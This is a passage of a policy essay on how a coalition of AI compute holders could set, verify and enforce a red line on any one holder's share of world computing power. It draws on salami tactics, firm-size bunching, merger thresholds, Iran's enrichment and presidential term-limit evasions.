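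In either case the government never faced a joint refusal. The companies had not agreed on what each would do if a customer punished one of them for keeping a limit that several claimed to share. The refusing company lost business that a competitor could take. A pledge in January that no signatory would accept a contract taken from another for this reason might have changed the outcome. A lawyer would also have had to approve it, since an agreement among competitors to turn down a customer is a kind of boycott too.

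### The coalition as a danger in itself

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to letting the leading companies set shared limits at all. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he accepts that AI needs guardrails but calls a few dominant companies writing the rules and setting the pace for everyone "a cartel by any other name."

He offers two precedents. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave official status to three credit-rating firms and never published how others could qualify. The firms collected their fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. There were still only three 25 years later, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities that helped cause the financial crisis. In 1985 European carmakers won a broad exemption from competition law by arguing that cars were complex and dangerous, so manufacturers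 needed control over who sold and repaired them.

Others have made related complaints. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei proposed a slowdown while his own company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Allyn (2026) reports critics' fear that a slowdown would keep the leading companies ahead just as others were trying to catch up. When six companies signed the White House accord that September, Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as telling the companies to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves."

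Gomez also has a commercial interest, since Cohere competes with the companies he criticises, but that does not make him wrong. A limit on the speed of AI development keeps the leading companies ahead, and a small company will find it more expensive to follow rules built around a large one's practices. The companies' best reply is that they have not asked to judge themselves. Amodei's plan would put outside evaluators in every frontier company and have governments require this. OpenAI also lists preventing concentrated power among the benefits of competition, though this does not commit it to anything.

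The objection is weaker against a line on share than against a common limit on capability, because a line on share restrains only a company or state that is already very large. A newcomer with 2 percent of the world's computing power is far below 25 percent. The objection applies more strongly to the response. If one of the six holders reaches 25 percent, the other five have 75 percent between them, and an agreement that lets them act together against it could also let them crush a newcomer or dictate prices.

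The holders could reduce this risk through the terms of the agreement. The members should be able to impose the embargo only after a verdict from a body that they neither appoint alone nor pay for results, which would avoid the fault Gomez finds in the rating firms. The embargo should end automatically when the target's share falls, and any company or state that accepts the same line should be able to join. Above all, the line has to apply to the five themselves. If one of them used the embargo to take over the sixth holder's customers and passed 25 percent, the same verdict and embargo should follow.

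## Stopping just short of the line

Suppose the five holders have put the line at 30 percent of the world's AI computing power, and the sixth grows to 29.9 percent and stops. The inspectors have nothing to announce, and the five have no grounds for an embargo, even though the sixth now has more than twice as much computing power as any of them.

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling compared this sort of advance to the way a child gets into the water after his parents have told him not to. He sits on the bank and dips his feet in, then stands up, which puts no more of him under water. Soon he is wading, then wading a little deeper, arguing that he keeps coming back to the shallows. Before long his parents are begging him to stay where they can see him.

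Salami tactics means advancing by steps that are each too small to provoke a response. Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, traces the name to at least the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have beaten his rivals by getting them to cut off ever larger parts of their own parties, like slices of salami. Maass lists several conditions that make the method attractive, including retaliation that hurts the side carrying it out, gains that nobody is likely to reverse, easy individual steps, and a way to calm fears about what comes next. All four apply to the sixth holder. An embargo hurts those who impose it, nobody is likely to dismantle a finished data centre, and a company can say that it is growing to serve its customers.

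A declared line helps by making one of the small steps conspicuous, but it also makes the steps below it safer to take. Schelling pointed out that "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes that stopping will keep him safe. If the five were going to impose the embargo at 29 percent anyway, the sixth would gain nothing by stopping there. Any threat therefore permits steps up to its line, and the five can choose how much to permit but cannot remove that permission through better drafting.

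Salami tactics may be rarer than people think. In *Red Lines in Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2017), Dan Altman and Nicholas Miller count only a few cases since 1918 in which one state repeatedly took small pieces of another's territory, including Germany in the 1930s and the long contest over the Spratly Islands. But computing power suits the method better than land does, because it grows a few chips at a time, while each seizure of land is a separate act that people notice.

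### Who stops and who crosses

Suppose the sixth holder gains 1 from each percentage point of share up to its ideal share, and nothing from points beyond that. If it reaches 30 percent, the others respond, which lowers its payoff by 15.

| Ideal share | Value of stopping just below 30 | Value of going on to the ideal share | What the holder does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | about 30 | 35 − 15 = 20 | Stops just short |
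| 44% | about 30 | 44 − 15 = 29 | Stops just short |
| 46% | about 30 | 46 − 15 = 31 | Crosses |
| 60% | about 30 | 60 − 15 = 45 | Crosses |

A holder whose ideal is between 30 and 45 percent stops just below the line, and one that wants more than 45 accepts the penalty and keeps growing, so no holder would choose to end up between 30 and 45. Economists call this bunching, where actors cluster just below a threshold and leave a gap above it.

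The line therefore works best on holders with moderate ambitions but fails on those the coalition has most reason to fear. Stopping a holder that wanted 60 percent would take a penalty of at least 30. A holder that goes past 30 percent knowing the penalty probably wants more than 45, so the five shouldn't expect it to settle at 32.

With a graduated response, the five could start at 20 percent and impose a penalty of 1.5 on the sixth holder for each further point, so that the total would still be 15 at 30 percent. Every holder with an ideal above 20 would then stop at 20, even one that wanted 60, because the penalty for each further point would exceed the point's value. However, if the sixth valued each point at 2, it would accept the penalties and continue to its ideal. The single penalty at 30 would still have stopped such a holder if its ideal was below 37.5. The five might want both a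 penalty that rises from 20 and a larger penalty at 30.

Gradual pressure can also be easier to apply. In June 1945 French troops occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans, and their commanders announced they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left. The French depended on those supplies, and according to Schelling, the message worked without giving them anything to fight. The holders could similarly cut chip sales by a tenth for each point above 20. But they would have to agree on the measurement every time, and each cut would give a reluctant member another chance to object.

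### French companies with 49 employees

France offers a large natural test of bunching. When a company there reached 50 employees, it took on extra duties, including a works council with its own budget, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied manufacturers using data from 1995 to 2007. In its model, a manager faces the same choice as the sixth holder: stay at 49 employees or jump to a size at which the extra duties are worth bearing.

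Garicano and colleagues found a bulge of companies at 49 employees, a sharp drop at 50, and fewer companies than expected until about 59. About 12 percent of companies with exactly 49 employees had the same number a year later, compared with 4 percent of those with 47 and 2 percent of those with 52. From the shape of the distribution, they estimated that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour.

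Many of these companies may not have stopped growing. The employee numbers came from tax returns, on which companies report their own size. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) counted the employees again from payroll records, using the same definition, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of companies that reported too few employees jumped from about 50 to 70 percent at the threshold. Companies with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, those with 51 to leave out two, and so on.

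A false number on the tax return carried almost no risk, because it did not affect the company's taxes and inspectors had no reason to check it. Errors in payroll records, by contrast, could lead to heavy fines. The false number also helped companies avoid having a works council. The share of companies with one jumped from about 25 to 60 percent when the *reported* size passed 49, probably because unions and employees relied on the published number.

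Garicano and colleagues had also tried payroll data and found a less distinct jump. They argue that their cost estimate still holds because it depends mainly on the number of larger companies. They may be right, but the recount by Askenazy and colleagues is convincing about the spike itself because it compares like with like.

The five holders need to distinguish a company that really stops at 29.9 percent, and so complies, from one that reports 29.9 percent but owns 33 and has secretly crossed the line. The inspectors should therefore prefer numbers that someone other than the company has a reason to get right, such as electricity bills and chip makers' sales records.

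They also won't be able to detect bunching as economists do, by looking for a spike among thousands of companies, because there are only six holders. They could instead watch each holder over time. If the sixth holder gains two points a month for half a year and then stops at 29.9, that would justify an extra inspection. But stopping below a line is weak evidence by itself. Most of Anthropic's models this year fell below the compute threshold in state law, but the company was probably not trying to avoid it, since it has asked for a lower threshold.

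### Mergers too small to report

Since 1976, companies planning a merger above a certain size have had to notify the US government first. In 2001 the government raised that line from $15 million to $50 million. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) found that antitrust investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Mergers between companies in different industries did not rise in the same way, which suggests that competitors were responding to the lack of scrutiny. The change concentrated more than $50 billion of US output over ten years, according to the American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019).

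Companies also adjust their deals to fit under the threshold. John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2023) found about 40 percent more deals than expected just below it. Buyers and sellers have some freedom in how they value a company, so they can bring a deal under the threshold without changing what is being sold.

Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepts that the higher threshold led to more mergers but objects that Wollmann did not show they did any harm. The industry categories in the data are far broader than the markets antitrust authorities look at, so two companies in the same category may not compete. This is a fair objection to the word "stealth", but it matters less for the holders, who need to know whether companies respond to a line at all.

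Stapp also notes that before the change, the government blocked only about 13 mergers a year, out of roughly 3,000 deals. The competitors who held back before 2001 must therefore have been responding mostly to the prospect of an investigation. That is encouraging for a coalition that can carry out many inspections but very few embargoes.

### Iran below Israel's line

On 27 September 2012, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu held up a cartoon of a bomb at the UN General Assembly and drew a red line across it. Iran was enriching uranium, or raising the proportion of the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. That proportion is below 1 percent in natural uranium and about 90 percent in weapons. Netanyahu wanted Iran stopped before it had enough medium-enriched uranium for one bomb, which observers took to mean roughly 240 kilograms of 20 percent enriched uranium in gas form.

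Over the next fourteen months Iran produced enough uranium to cross that line but kept its stockpile below it. By November 2013 it had produced more than 400 kilograms. It had converted about half of this into an oxide for reactor fuel, which would take longer to enrich further, and had about 196 kilograms of gas left. Meanwhile it increased its centrifuges, the machines that do the enriching, from roughly 12,000 to 19,000, which could have allowed it to turn the uranium into a bomb more quickly.

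An interim agreement that month stopped production at 20 percent, and the 2015 nuclear deal set much stricter limits. Netanyahu's line may have contributed to Iran's restraint, since he had threatened force and international inspectors regularly published the size of the stockpile. But Iran also wanted relief from sanctions, and in June 2013 it elected a president who had promised to negotiate, so it is hard to say how much the line contributed.

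Iran went much further after the United States left the deal. According to the Arms Control Association (2024), starting in 2019 Iran first resumed activities from before 2015, such as holding a stockpile above the deal's limit and enriching uranium to 20 percent. In April 2021 it began enriching to 60 percent. Ploughshares' *Military Action Will Not Solve the Challenge of Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) reports that by June 2025 experts thought Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for 10 to 12 warheads, if enriched further.

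Iran still had not enriched uranium to 90 percent, the level that Americans had long treated as decisive. Stopping at 60 percent gave up little, because about 99 percent of the work of reaching 90 percent is done by then. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) had warned that singling out 90 percent gave the impression that Washington would tolerate other steps towards a weapon, such as designing and testing a warhead. Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment plants in June 2025. The Arms Control Association's *Trump’s Chaotic and Reckless Iran Nuclear Policy* (2026) notes that the attacks did not remove or help account for 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent.

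Altman and Miller identify four weaknesses in a red line that help explain this history:

- It may be arbitrary, so that a step across it looks much like the step before.
- It may be imprecise, so that nobody is sure where it lies.
- It may be unverifiable, so that nobody can prove a crossing.
- It may be incomplete, so that a state can reach the same goal another way.

Netanyahu's line was fairly precise, and inspectors could check it, but it was incomplete because it did not cover centrifuges. A ban on "pursuing" nuclear weapons would be more complete but very hard to verify. Decades later, scholars still disagree about whether Argentina, Australia, Egypt and Taiwan pursued them or only explored the idea. The holders' line on computing power is arbitrary. It is also incomplete, since a holder could stop buying chips and work on better algorithms, much as a developer under a cap on pretraining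 loss could move its effort to later training.

Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, argues that early efforts against an Iranian bomb focused too much on where to put a red line. He says governments like tangible indicators and so give too little attention to what the other side is trying to achieve. The warning is reasonable for the holders too. A holder at 29.9 percent that welcomes inspectors and sells access to its best models is less worrying than one at 24 percent that does neither. The EU deals with this by letting officials designate a model below its compute threshold. But if the five often punished holders below the line, they would weaken the assurance that makes stopping worthwhile.

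### Jumping past the line

A holder that expects a response at 30 percent can also try to get well past 30 before anyone can organise that response. Political scientists call this a fait accompli, which Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, defines as taking a limited gain without permission in the hope that the other side will give way instead of escalating. His example is a thief with a gun who, without having to make a credible threat, grabs a man's wallet and bets that the man won't fight to get it back.

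*Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) finds that states have gained territory this way more often than by making threats. Two-thirds of the land grabs since 1918 targeted a grey area, such as an island between two countries or an unclear stretch of border. Of the 36 island seizures Altman counts in that period, only Argentina's seizure of the Falklands led to a war, and no third party ever fired a shot to defend the victim. That is a bad sign for a coalition in which most members would be third parties. However, an article in War on the Rocks notes that most cases involved small islands or rugged, thinly populated land. Countries may have stayed out because the land was not worth a war, whereas a holder's jump to 43 percent would threaten everyone.

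The sixth holder could raise its share quickly by buying another holder. If it has 29 percent and the other five have 14.2 percent each, merging with one of them would give it 43.2 percent. Before the merger, any three of the others could outweigh it. Afterwards, all four remaining holders would have to act together, because any three would have only 42.6 percent.

American companies used to do much the same. Before 1976, competitors often merged quickly and quietly, in what people called midnight mergers, and then fought the government in court for years. Stapp mentions a gas company that bought its only potential rival. The government's challenge lasted 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times. By the time the government won a case like this, the merged businesses might be too entangled to separate.

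A successful jump also leaves the coalition with a harder task. Schelling distinguished deterrence, which keeps someone from acting, from "compellence", which makes someone act. "Stop where you are" is a simple demand, but to demand "Go back", the five would have to agree on how far and by when, while the sixth was using its new chips.

Congress dealt with midnight mergers by requiring advance notice, and the holders could do the same to give each other warning of sudden steps. They could agree that a holder must give three months' notice before any purchase that would take it past 30 percent, and that going ahead without notice counts as crossing the line. The same rule could cover a large new data centre or a government's plan to take control of a company.

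The rule would not catch a jump that the sixth holder kept secret. Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy thought Iran was more likely to attempt a "sneakout" at hidden sites than an open dash for a bomb, because it expected inspectors to notice a dash within days. The five therefore need a response that still works after a secret jump. Altman suggests that if China seized the largest of the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls, Japan could occupy the smaller ones instead of attacking or giving in. After a secret merger, the four remaining holders could likewise pool their computing power, which would give them 56.8 percent.

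### How far below the danger point

The five need to respond before the sixth holder becomes too strong to resist, so the line has to leave them enough time to detect a crossing and act. Call the danger point D. Suppose the quantity they are watching doubles every d months, and detection and response together take t months.

If the sixth holder crosses a line at L, the quantity will have grown to L × 2^(t/d) by the time the response takes effect. This must be no more than D, so the highest safe line is:

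L = D ÷ 2^(t/d)

If t is nine months and d is six, 2^1.5 is about 2.8, so the line has to be at about a third of D. If the quantity doubles every three months instead, the line has to be at an eighth of D.

| Time to detect and respond | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 84% of D | 71% of D | 50% of D |
| 9 months | 59% of D | 35% of D | 13% of D |
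| 18 months | 35% of D | 13% of D | 2% of D |

The five should lower the line further to allow for measurement error. If the inspectors' figure could be 20 percent below the true one, the line should be multiplied by 0.8, which lowers it from an eighth to a tenth.

The fast columns are realistic for training. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite growth of about 4.5-fold a year in the compute used for the top models, which means it doubles every five and a half months. If better algorithms also halve the compute needed for a given performance every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the effective compute of a developer's largest run doubles in a little over three months. A nine-month delay is realistic too. The European Commission took almost eight months just to decide whether iPadOS was a gatekeeper.

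A share of computing power can't exceed 100 percent, so it can't keep doubling. In this example, the sixth holder instead gains two percentage points a month. Any three of the other five can outweigh it until it has 37.5 percent. The highest safe line is D − 2t, where D is that 37.5 percent and t is the number of months the five need to detect a crossing and respond. If they need nine months, the line can be no higher than 19.5 percent, which the sixth holder would reach only six weeks after its rise began. A line at 30 percent is safe only if they can detect the crossing and respond in less than four months.

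### Paying for an early line

Many holders that cross a low line would never have become dangerous. In many industries, about twice as many companies pass any given size as pass double that size. If the same is true of whatever the five are measuring, then for every holder that would go on to reach D, about three would cross a line at a third of D, and about eight would cross a line at an eighth of D.

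In the earlier example, each of the five gave up 2 to respond and gained 6 if the response succeeded. If they started an embargo at every crossing, they would recover their losses only if at least one crossing in three was genuine. With the line at a third of D, they would roughly break even. With it at an eighth of D, each would give up 16 over eight embargoes to gain 6 from the one genuine case, and the seven holders wrongly punished would suffer too. The coalition would probably stop responding long before the genuine case arrived.

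The five could respond to a crossing of the lower line by sending in inspectors, which would cost far less than an embargo. In the American dialysis industry, companies did not have to report small mergers in advance, and those mergers almost completely escaped enforcement. Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* estimates that making dialysis companies report every merger between 1996 and 2017 would have brought about $2 billion in benefits at a cost of $10 million.

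An early line that triggers only a small response also makes the later one safer to raise. If the inspectors have already visited, and the lawyers and chip sellers have prepared the embargo, the five might respond to the second crossing in three months instead of nine. With a doubling time of three months, they could then put the second line at half of D. Only about two holders would cross it for every genuine threat, so each of the five would give up 4 to gain 6. The sixth holder would take six months to get from the lower line to the higher one, which is long enough for a careful inspection.

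### Sharp lines and vague ones

If an actor seeking dominance will go right up to any line it can see, perhaps the five should hide the line. Schelling gave this idea some support. He thought uncertainty invites small challenges but can also discourage them if a country sometimes reacts when it doesn't have to. Someone who can't set up reliable tripwires may get a similar effect in the long run from an occasional booby trap placed at random.

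Suppose the five say only that they will respond somewhere between 25 and 35 percent, and the sixth thinks every point in that range equally likely. If its ideal share is 28 percent, it will stop at 25, because each further point would add 1 to its payoff but carry a 10 percent chance of a response that would subtract 15. With a sharp line at 30, it would have gone on to 28, so the coalition keeps its share three points lower by being vague.

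The result is worse if the sixth holder's ideal is 38. Its best plan is to creep up to 29 percent and stop there if nothing has happened. It has a 40 percent chance of setting off the response on the way. If that happens, it loses the 15 and has no further reason to hold back, so it goes on to 38. This plan is worth 26.6 to it on average, compared with 25 for stopping at 25. With a sharp line at 30, it would have stopped just below 30, and nobody would have needed an embargo.

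A clear line at 25 percent would stop both of these holders at 25. In this example, a lower, clear line would work better than a vague one, unless the five can't agree on where to put it.

Vagueness also makes it harder for the five to act together. A holder that sees a share of 31 percent would not know whether its partners thought it was time to act, and a declared line was supposed to remove that doubt. The five might privately agree on 28 percent and tell the sixth only that the line is somewhere between 25 and 35. But the sixth could learn the number by bribing just one of them.

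It would be safer to keep the line precise and make the inspections unpredictable. Suppose everyone knows that the line is 30 percent, but the inspectors choose the dates of their counts by lot. A holder could no longer cross the line just after the yearly count and rely on going undetected for months. This keeps most of the deterrent value of Schelling's booby traps, and the five still know exactly what they have promised to do.

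### Thresholds in the laboratory

*Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, gives further evidence about vague thresholds. In its experiments, groups of ten people decided how much of their own money to contribute to preventing a disaster. If contributions fell short of a threshold, everyone lost a large sum. Groups usually contributed enough when they knew exactly where the threshold was, even if the size of the loss was uncertain. But cooperation collapsed when they knew only the range in which the threshold lay.

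A simplified example shows why. Suppose each member of a group loses 1 for every unit they contribute, and would lose 15 in a disaster. If the group needs exactly 150 units and has 149, whoever adds the last one gives up 1 to avoid losing 15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more unit reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth 0.15 to the contributor. Nobody then has a selfish reason to contribute, even though the whole group would benefit.

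If the threshold is known to lie within a ten-unit range, contributing one more unit reduces the chance of disaster by ten percentage points. That reduction is worth 1.5, so contributing pays again. Barrett and Dannenberg found a similar dividing line in *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty About Climate Tipping Points* (2014). Groups often avoided the disaster when the range was narrow but almost always failed when it was wide. A little vagueness about the threshold may therefore do little harm.

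The five holders face a similar uncertainty about D. Nobody knows exactly how much computing power would make the sixth impossible to resist, so anyone who would rather keep selling it chips can argue that the danger is still far off. The holders could agree to treat a precise line well below the lowest plausible D as the threshold, but that might not be enough. Barrett and Dannenberg's groups could also propose a common target and make pledges before they paid, yet when the real threshold was uncertain, they agreed on a goal and then contributed too little to meet it.

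A target was not enough because nothing happened to a group that missed it. Crossing a natural threshold brings a penalty that nobody has to vote for, that nobody can prevent with a bribe, and that hurts people who stayed out as much as those who helped. An agreed line has none of these properties until the holders add them, for example with bonds that a member loses automatically if it keeps selling chips after the verdict. The advantage of an agreed line is that the holders can put it exactly where they want and tell everyone where it is, whereas people may learn where a natural threshold was only after they have crossed it.

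## Redefining the line

Holders that can put a line wherever they like can also move it later. Suppose the five have set theirs at 25 percent of the world's AI computing power, and the sixth has reached 24. It wants to keep growing without hiding chips or facing an embargo, so it tries to change what the agreement means. It could do this in four ways:

- changing the number, by persuading the others that 35 percent is now a more sensible limit
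- changing the measure, by arguing that inspectors should leave out chips it rents to customers, which would lower its share to 18 percent if it rents out a quarter of them
- denying that an event fits the definition, by calling its takeover of a rival a partnership
- changing who decides, by getting friendlier inspectors appointed

The sixth can gain by convincing only some of the five holders. In Weingast's model, citizens resist together only if they agree on what counts as a transgression, so a ruler can gain just by starting an argument about it. If two of the five accept the new definition, the other three can still stop the sixth, but only if all three act.

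### How presidents outlast their term limits

Presidential term limits are probably the closest older example of a line drawn against one person's dominance. They are unusually clear because anyone can count how many terms a president has served.

*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley et al., 2020) traced how 234 presidents in 106 countries dealt with their term limits from 2000 onwards. About a third of those who reached the end of their last permitted term tried to stay. Outside the strongest democracies, about half did. Of the 60 attempts, 40 succeeded. None of the presidents who tried to stay simply ignored the constitution.

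| Main method | What it changes | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | Usually the number or length of terms | 40 | 25 |
| Asking a court to reinterpret the limit | What the limit means | 6 | 5 |
| Ruling through a chosen successor | Nothing, since the limit covers only the office | 6 | 2 |
| Adopting a new constitution and restarting the count | Which terms count | 5 | 5 |
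| Delaying the election | When the term ends | 3 | 3 |

Amendment is the most open of these methods, and 15 of the 40 attempts failed. In 12 of those 15, the president met unexpected resistance. An amendment needs a vote in parliament and often a referendum, which gives opposition parties, unions and churches a shared cause and a date to organise around. A court can remove the limit with much less warning.

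The quieter methods may have succeeded partly because of which presidents chose them, since a president who already controls the judges is more likely to ask for their opinion. There are also only a few cases of each method. All 16 proposals to abolish the term limit succeeded, but 11 of the 15 proposals to add a single term failed. Salami tactics would suggest that the modest request is safer. Versteeg and colleagues think this result also reflects who made each proposal, with the strongest presidents trying to abolish the limit and weaker ones asking for one more term.

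Courts rarely protected term limits. Colombia's Constitutional Court stopped President Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term in 2010, and it was the only national court in the survey to succeed. Niger's court tried in 2009, but President Mamadou Tandja replaced its judges and held his referendum anyway. Courts helped the president in some way in about 30 percent of the successful evasions.

### Burkina Faso and Bolivia

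Blaise Compaoré took power in Burkina Faso in a 1987 coup. The 1991 constitution allowed him two seven-year terms, but he had the limit removed in 1997. A new limit of two five-year terms followed in 2000. Compaoré successfully argued that his earlier terms did not count towards it, so he could run again in 2005 and 2010.

In 2014 he tried to change the limit again, and he seemed to have enough votes in parliament to avoid a referendum. But several prominent allies had left him to form an opposition party, and tens of thousands of people protested. On 30 October protesters set fire to the parliament building, and the army then forced him to resign. People rallied around the limit successfully only the third time he tried to evade it, when he had been in power for 27 years. A coalition facing an AI holder whose strength grows every month would have to respond to the first evasion.

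Bolivia's 2009 constitution limited presidents to two consecutive terms. In 2013 the constitutional court ruled that President Evo Morales's first term did not count because it had begun under the old constitution. In February 2016 he asked voters to let him run yet again, and they narrowly refused, but a court later allowed it.

The court abolished the term limit in November 2017 anyway. Its judges held that the limit violated the right to take part in politics under the American Convention on Human Rights. They also concluded that the drafters of the constitution had accepted the limit only as a compromise, although they had written it into four articles. Bolivians had elected these judges, but from candidates approved by a legislature that Morales's party dominated.

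Morales ran in October 2019 and resigned three weeks later, after protests and a call from the head of the army for him to step down. The protests were mainly about the vote count, so it is hard to say how much the term limit contributed.

The judges responsible for interpreting the convention rejected the Bolivian reading in the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Unlimited Presidential Reelection Violates the Convention and the American Declaration* (2021), an opinion announced in August 2021, almost two years after the election. According to MercoPress' *IACH rules presidential reelection not a human right* (2021), the opinion destroyed the rationale for Morales's candidacy.

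An outside court was more useful in Guyana, where a citizen sued to let a former president run again. Guyana's appeal court agreed that the term limit was invalid, but in 2018 the Caribbean Court of Justice, Guyana's final court of appeal, reversed the decision. One case proves little, but a president has much less influence over a court that serves several countries than over a national one. The five holders should let a body that none of them can staff alone make the final decision on what their line means, and it should rule before the next inspection.

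### Replacing the judges first

El Salvador's 1983 constitution seemed to guard thoroughly against presidential re-election. Olmedo (2025), in *From Term Limits to No Limits*, counts six provisions against it. One took citizenship rights away from anyone who promoted re-election, and another held that violating the rule "compels insurrection". A third made the limit impossible to amend. Any other amendment needed the approval of two successive legislatures, with an election between them.

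President Nayib Bukele's party won two-thirds of the legislature in 2021, and the limit then came down in four steps:

1. On 1 May 2021 the new legislature dismissed all the judges of the constitutional chamber and appointed replacements the same day.
2. In September the new judges ruled that the ban on a second consecutive term applied only to the previous president and not to the sitting one. Bukele ran again and won in 2024.
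3. In April 2024 the outgoing legislature voted to let a single legislature amend the constitution, and the next one ratified this in January 2025. The new text still prohibited changes to the rules on re-election.
4. On 31 July 2025 the legislature changed those rules anyway, by 57 votes to 3, in three hours and 47 minutes.

Under the old procedure, ratification would have had to wait for an election. According to Human Rights Watch's *El Salvador's Democracy Is Dying* (2025), the legislature approved the amendment at 8 p.m. and "ratified" it two hours later.

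By the time anyone changed the limit itself, no independent court remained to object. The five holders should therefore worry most about an attempt to replace the inspectors. They could agree that a holder crosses the line if it dismisses or bypasses the inspectors, even if it has only 20 percent of the computing power.

That would not have saved El Salvador's limit, because few of the people it protected were willing to defend it. Olmedo reports that 67.3 percent of Salvadorans had some or a lot of confidence in Bukele, whose campaign against gangs had sharply reduced murders. But 57.9 percent also thought that criticising him or his government could bring them trouble, so some of the apparent support may have been fear. An AI holder that sells cheap, useful models could make its customers similarly grateful and wary of criticising it.

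### When a coup is not called a coup

Two well-known rules set penalties for coups. Under declarations and treaties going back to 2000, the African Union suspends any member whose government changes unconstitutionally. Amani Africa's *A moment of reckoning for the AU in Chad* describes the penalty as automatic and without exceptions. In the United States, every foreign aid law since the 1986 budget year has cut off certain aid after a military coup against a "duly elected" leader. But the Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2023) points out that the law does not define "duly elected". It also sets no deadline for deciding whether a coup has happened.

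#### Egypt, 2013

On 3 July 2013 the Egyptian army removed President Mohamed Morsi, who had won a free election the year before. Three weeks later the US government said it would not determine whether this was a coup. *U.S. Foreign Aid and Morsi's Ouster* (Jahangiri and Aziz, 2013) explains that avoiding the decision allowed the US to keep sending Egypt $1.5 billion a year. The aid was connected with Egypt's peace treaty with Israel and paid for American weapons.

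The Center for Global Development noted that the clause also covered coups in which the army played "a decisive role", and that it contained no waiver. A Senate amendment of 31 July, printed in the Congressional Record's *Volume 159, Number 112* (2013), would have applied the clause to Egypt. It listed six countries that had lost aid after coups, including Thailand, Mali and Honduras. The Senate rejected it by 86 votes to 13.

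The missing waiver may have made the dispute worse, because the government could not call the event a coup and keep the aid, and it chose to say nothing. Congress added a waiver in the 2023 budget year, so an administration can now acknowledge a coup and continue the aid for stated reasons. This weakens the response but makes the coup easier to announce, so other countries can still learn what has happened. The five holders might want a similar exception for essential services such as hospitals, so that no holder has to deny a crossing in order to keep them running.

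#### Zimbabwe, 2017

In November 2017 Zimbabwe's army confined President Robert Mugabe to his home and announced on television that this was not a military takeover. Mugabe had angered much of his party by favouring his wife, Grace, as his successor. The party dismissed him as its leader, parliament began to impeach him, and he resigned within a week. The African Union did not suspend Zimbabwe. American officials also had a way to avoid applying the clause in American law, because it protects only a "duly elected" leader. The 2021 edition of the Congressional Research Service's report indicates that officials considered flaws in Mugabe's last election when interpreting the clause.

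The generals had replaced the president by force but made it look like a resignation. The sixth holder could do much the same by threatening to cut off a smaller rival's chip supply until its owners agreed to a sale that was voluntary only in form.

#### Chad, 2021

President Idriss Déby of Chad died on 20 April 2021 after visiting troops at the front. The army suspended the constitution, dissolved parliament and put his son Mahamat in charge. On 14 May the African Union's Peace and Security Council effectively accepted the army's plan for an 18-month transition. According to allAfrica's *The African Union's Peace and Security Dilemma*, the council argued that the threats to Chad's security needed a special response. Africanews' *Coups why the AU acted tough on Mali but ignored Chad* (2021) contrasts this acceptance with the council's suspension of Mali a few weeks later.

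Amani Africa's *Consideration of the Fact-Finding Mission on Chad* calls this the first time the council had failed to call a military seizure of power a coup. This claim evidently leaves out Zimbabwe, which suggests that the generals there had persuaded others that theirs was not a coup. Handy (2021), in *AU balancing act on Chad's coup sets a disturbing precedent*, thought that disagreement among African states had produced a compromise based on questionable assumptions.

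The army later extended the transition, and security forces violently put down protests. Civil society groups complained in a letter quoted by GhanaWeb (2022) that the army had taken the council's passivity as a "green light". Mahamat Déby won the presidential election in May 2024, although the African Union's charter bars coup leaders from standing in the election that follows a coup.

Chad escaped suspension largely because its neighbours needed its army. The five holders would be similarly tempted to excuse the sixth if it made the chips or models they relied on most.

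#### Do coup clauses deter coups?

According to GhanaWeb, there were 20 coups in the African Union's first 20 years, and all but those in Zimbabwe and Chad led to suspension. Members therefore applied the rule nine times out of ten, which is fairly reliable by international standards and far more reliable than Obama's red line in Syria.

There is less evidence that such rules prevent coups. In *Coups and Democracy* (2014), the political scientists Nikolay Marinov and Hein Goemans found that most successful coups before 1991 installed lasting rulers, but most after that led to competitive elections, particularly in countries that depended on Western aid. They also think international pressure helps explain why coups became rarer. But much else changed when the Cold War ended, and their comparison does not isolate the effect of any one clause. It better supports the idea that the threat of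 losing aid changes what soldiers do after a coup.

Coups then became more common again while the rules stayed the same. According to a 2022 speech on South Africa's People's Assembly site, the African Union had never before suspended four members in one year for unconstitutional changes of government. ISS's *The PSC and Chad* calls the Chad decision part of a "gradual dilution" of the union's rules. That decision can't fully explain the rise in coups, since the first of Mali's two coups came eight months before Déby's death. Suspension may be too mild a penalty to deter coups, because it mainly excludes the country from the union's meetings.

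The penalty can also weaken after the union has imposed it. Sudan has been suspended since its coup of October 2021. In *AU's Sudan Dilemma*, Saeed describes how Egypt used its turn as chair of the council in February 2026 to promote a "step-by-step" return.

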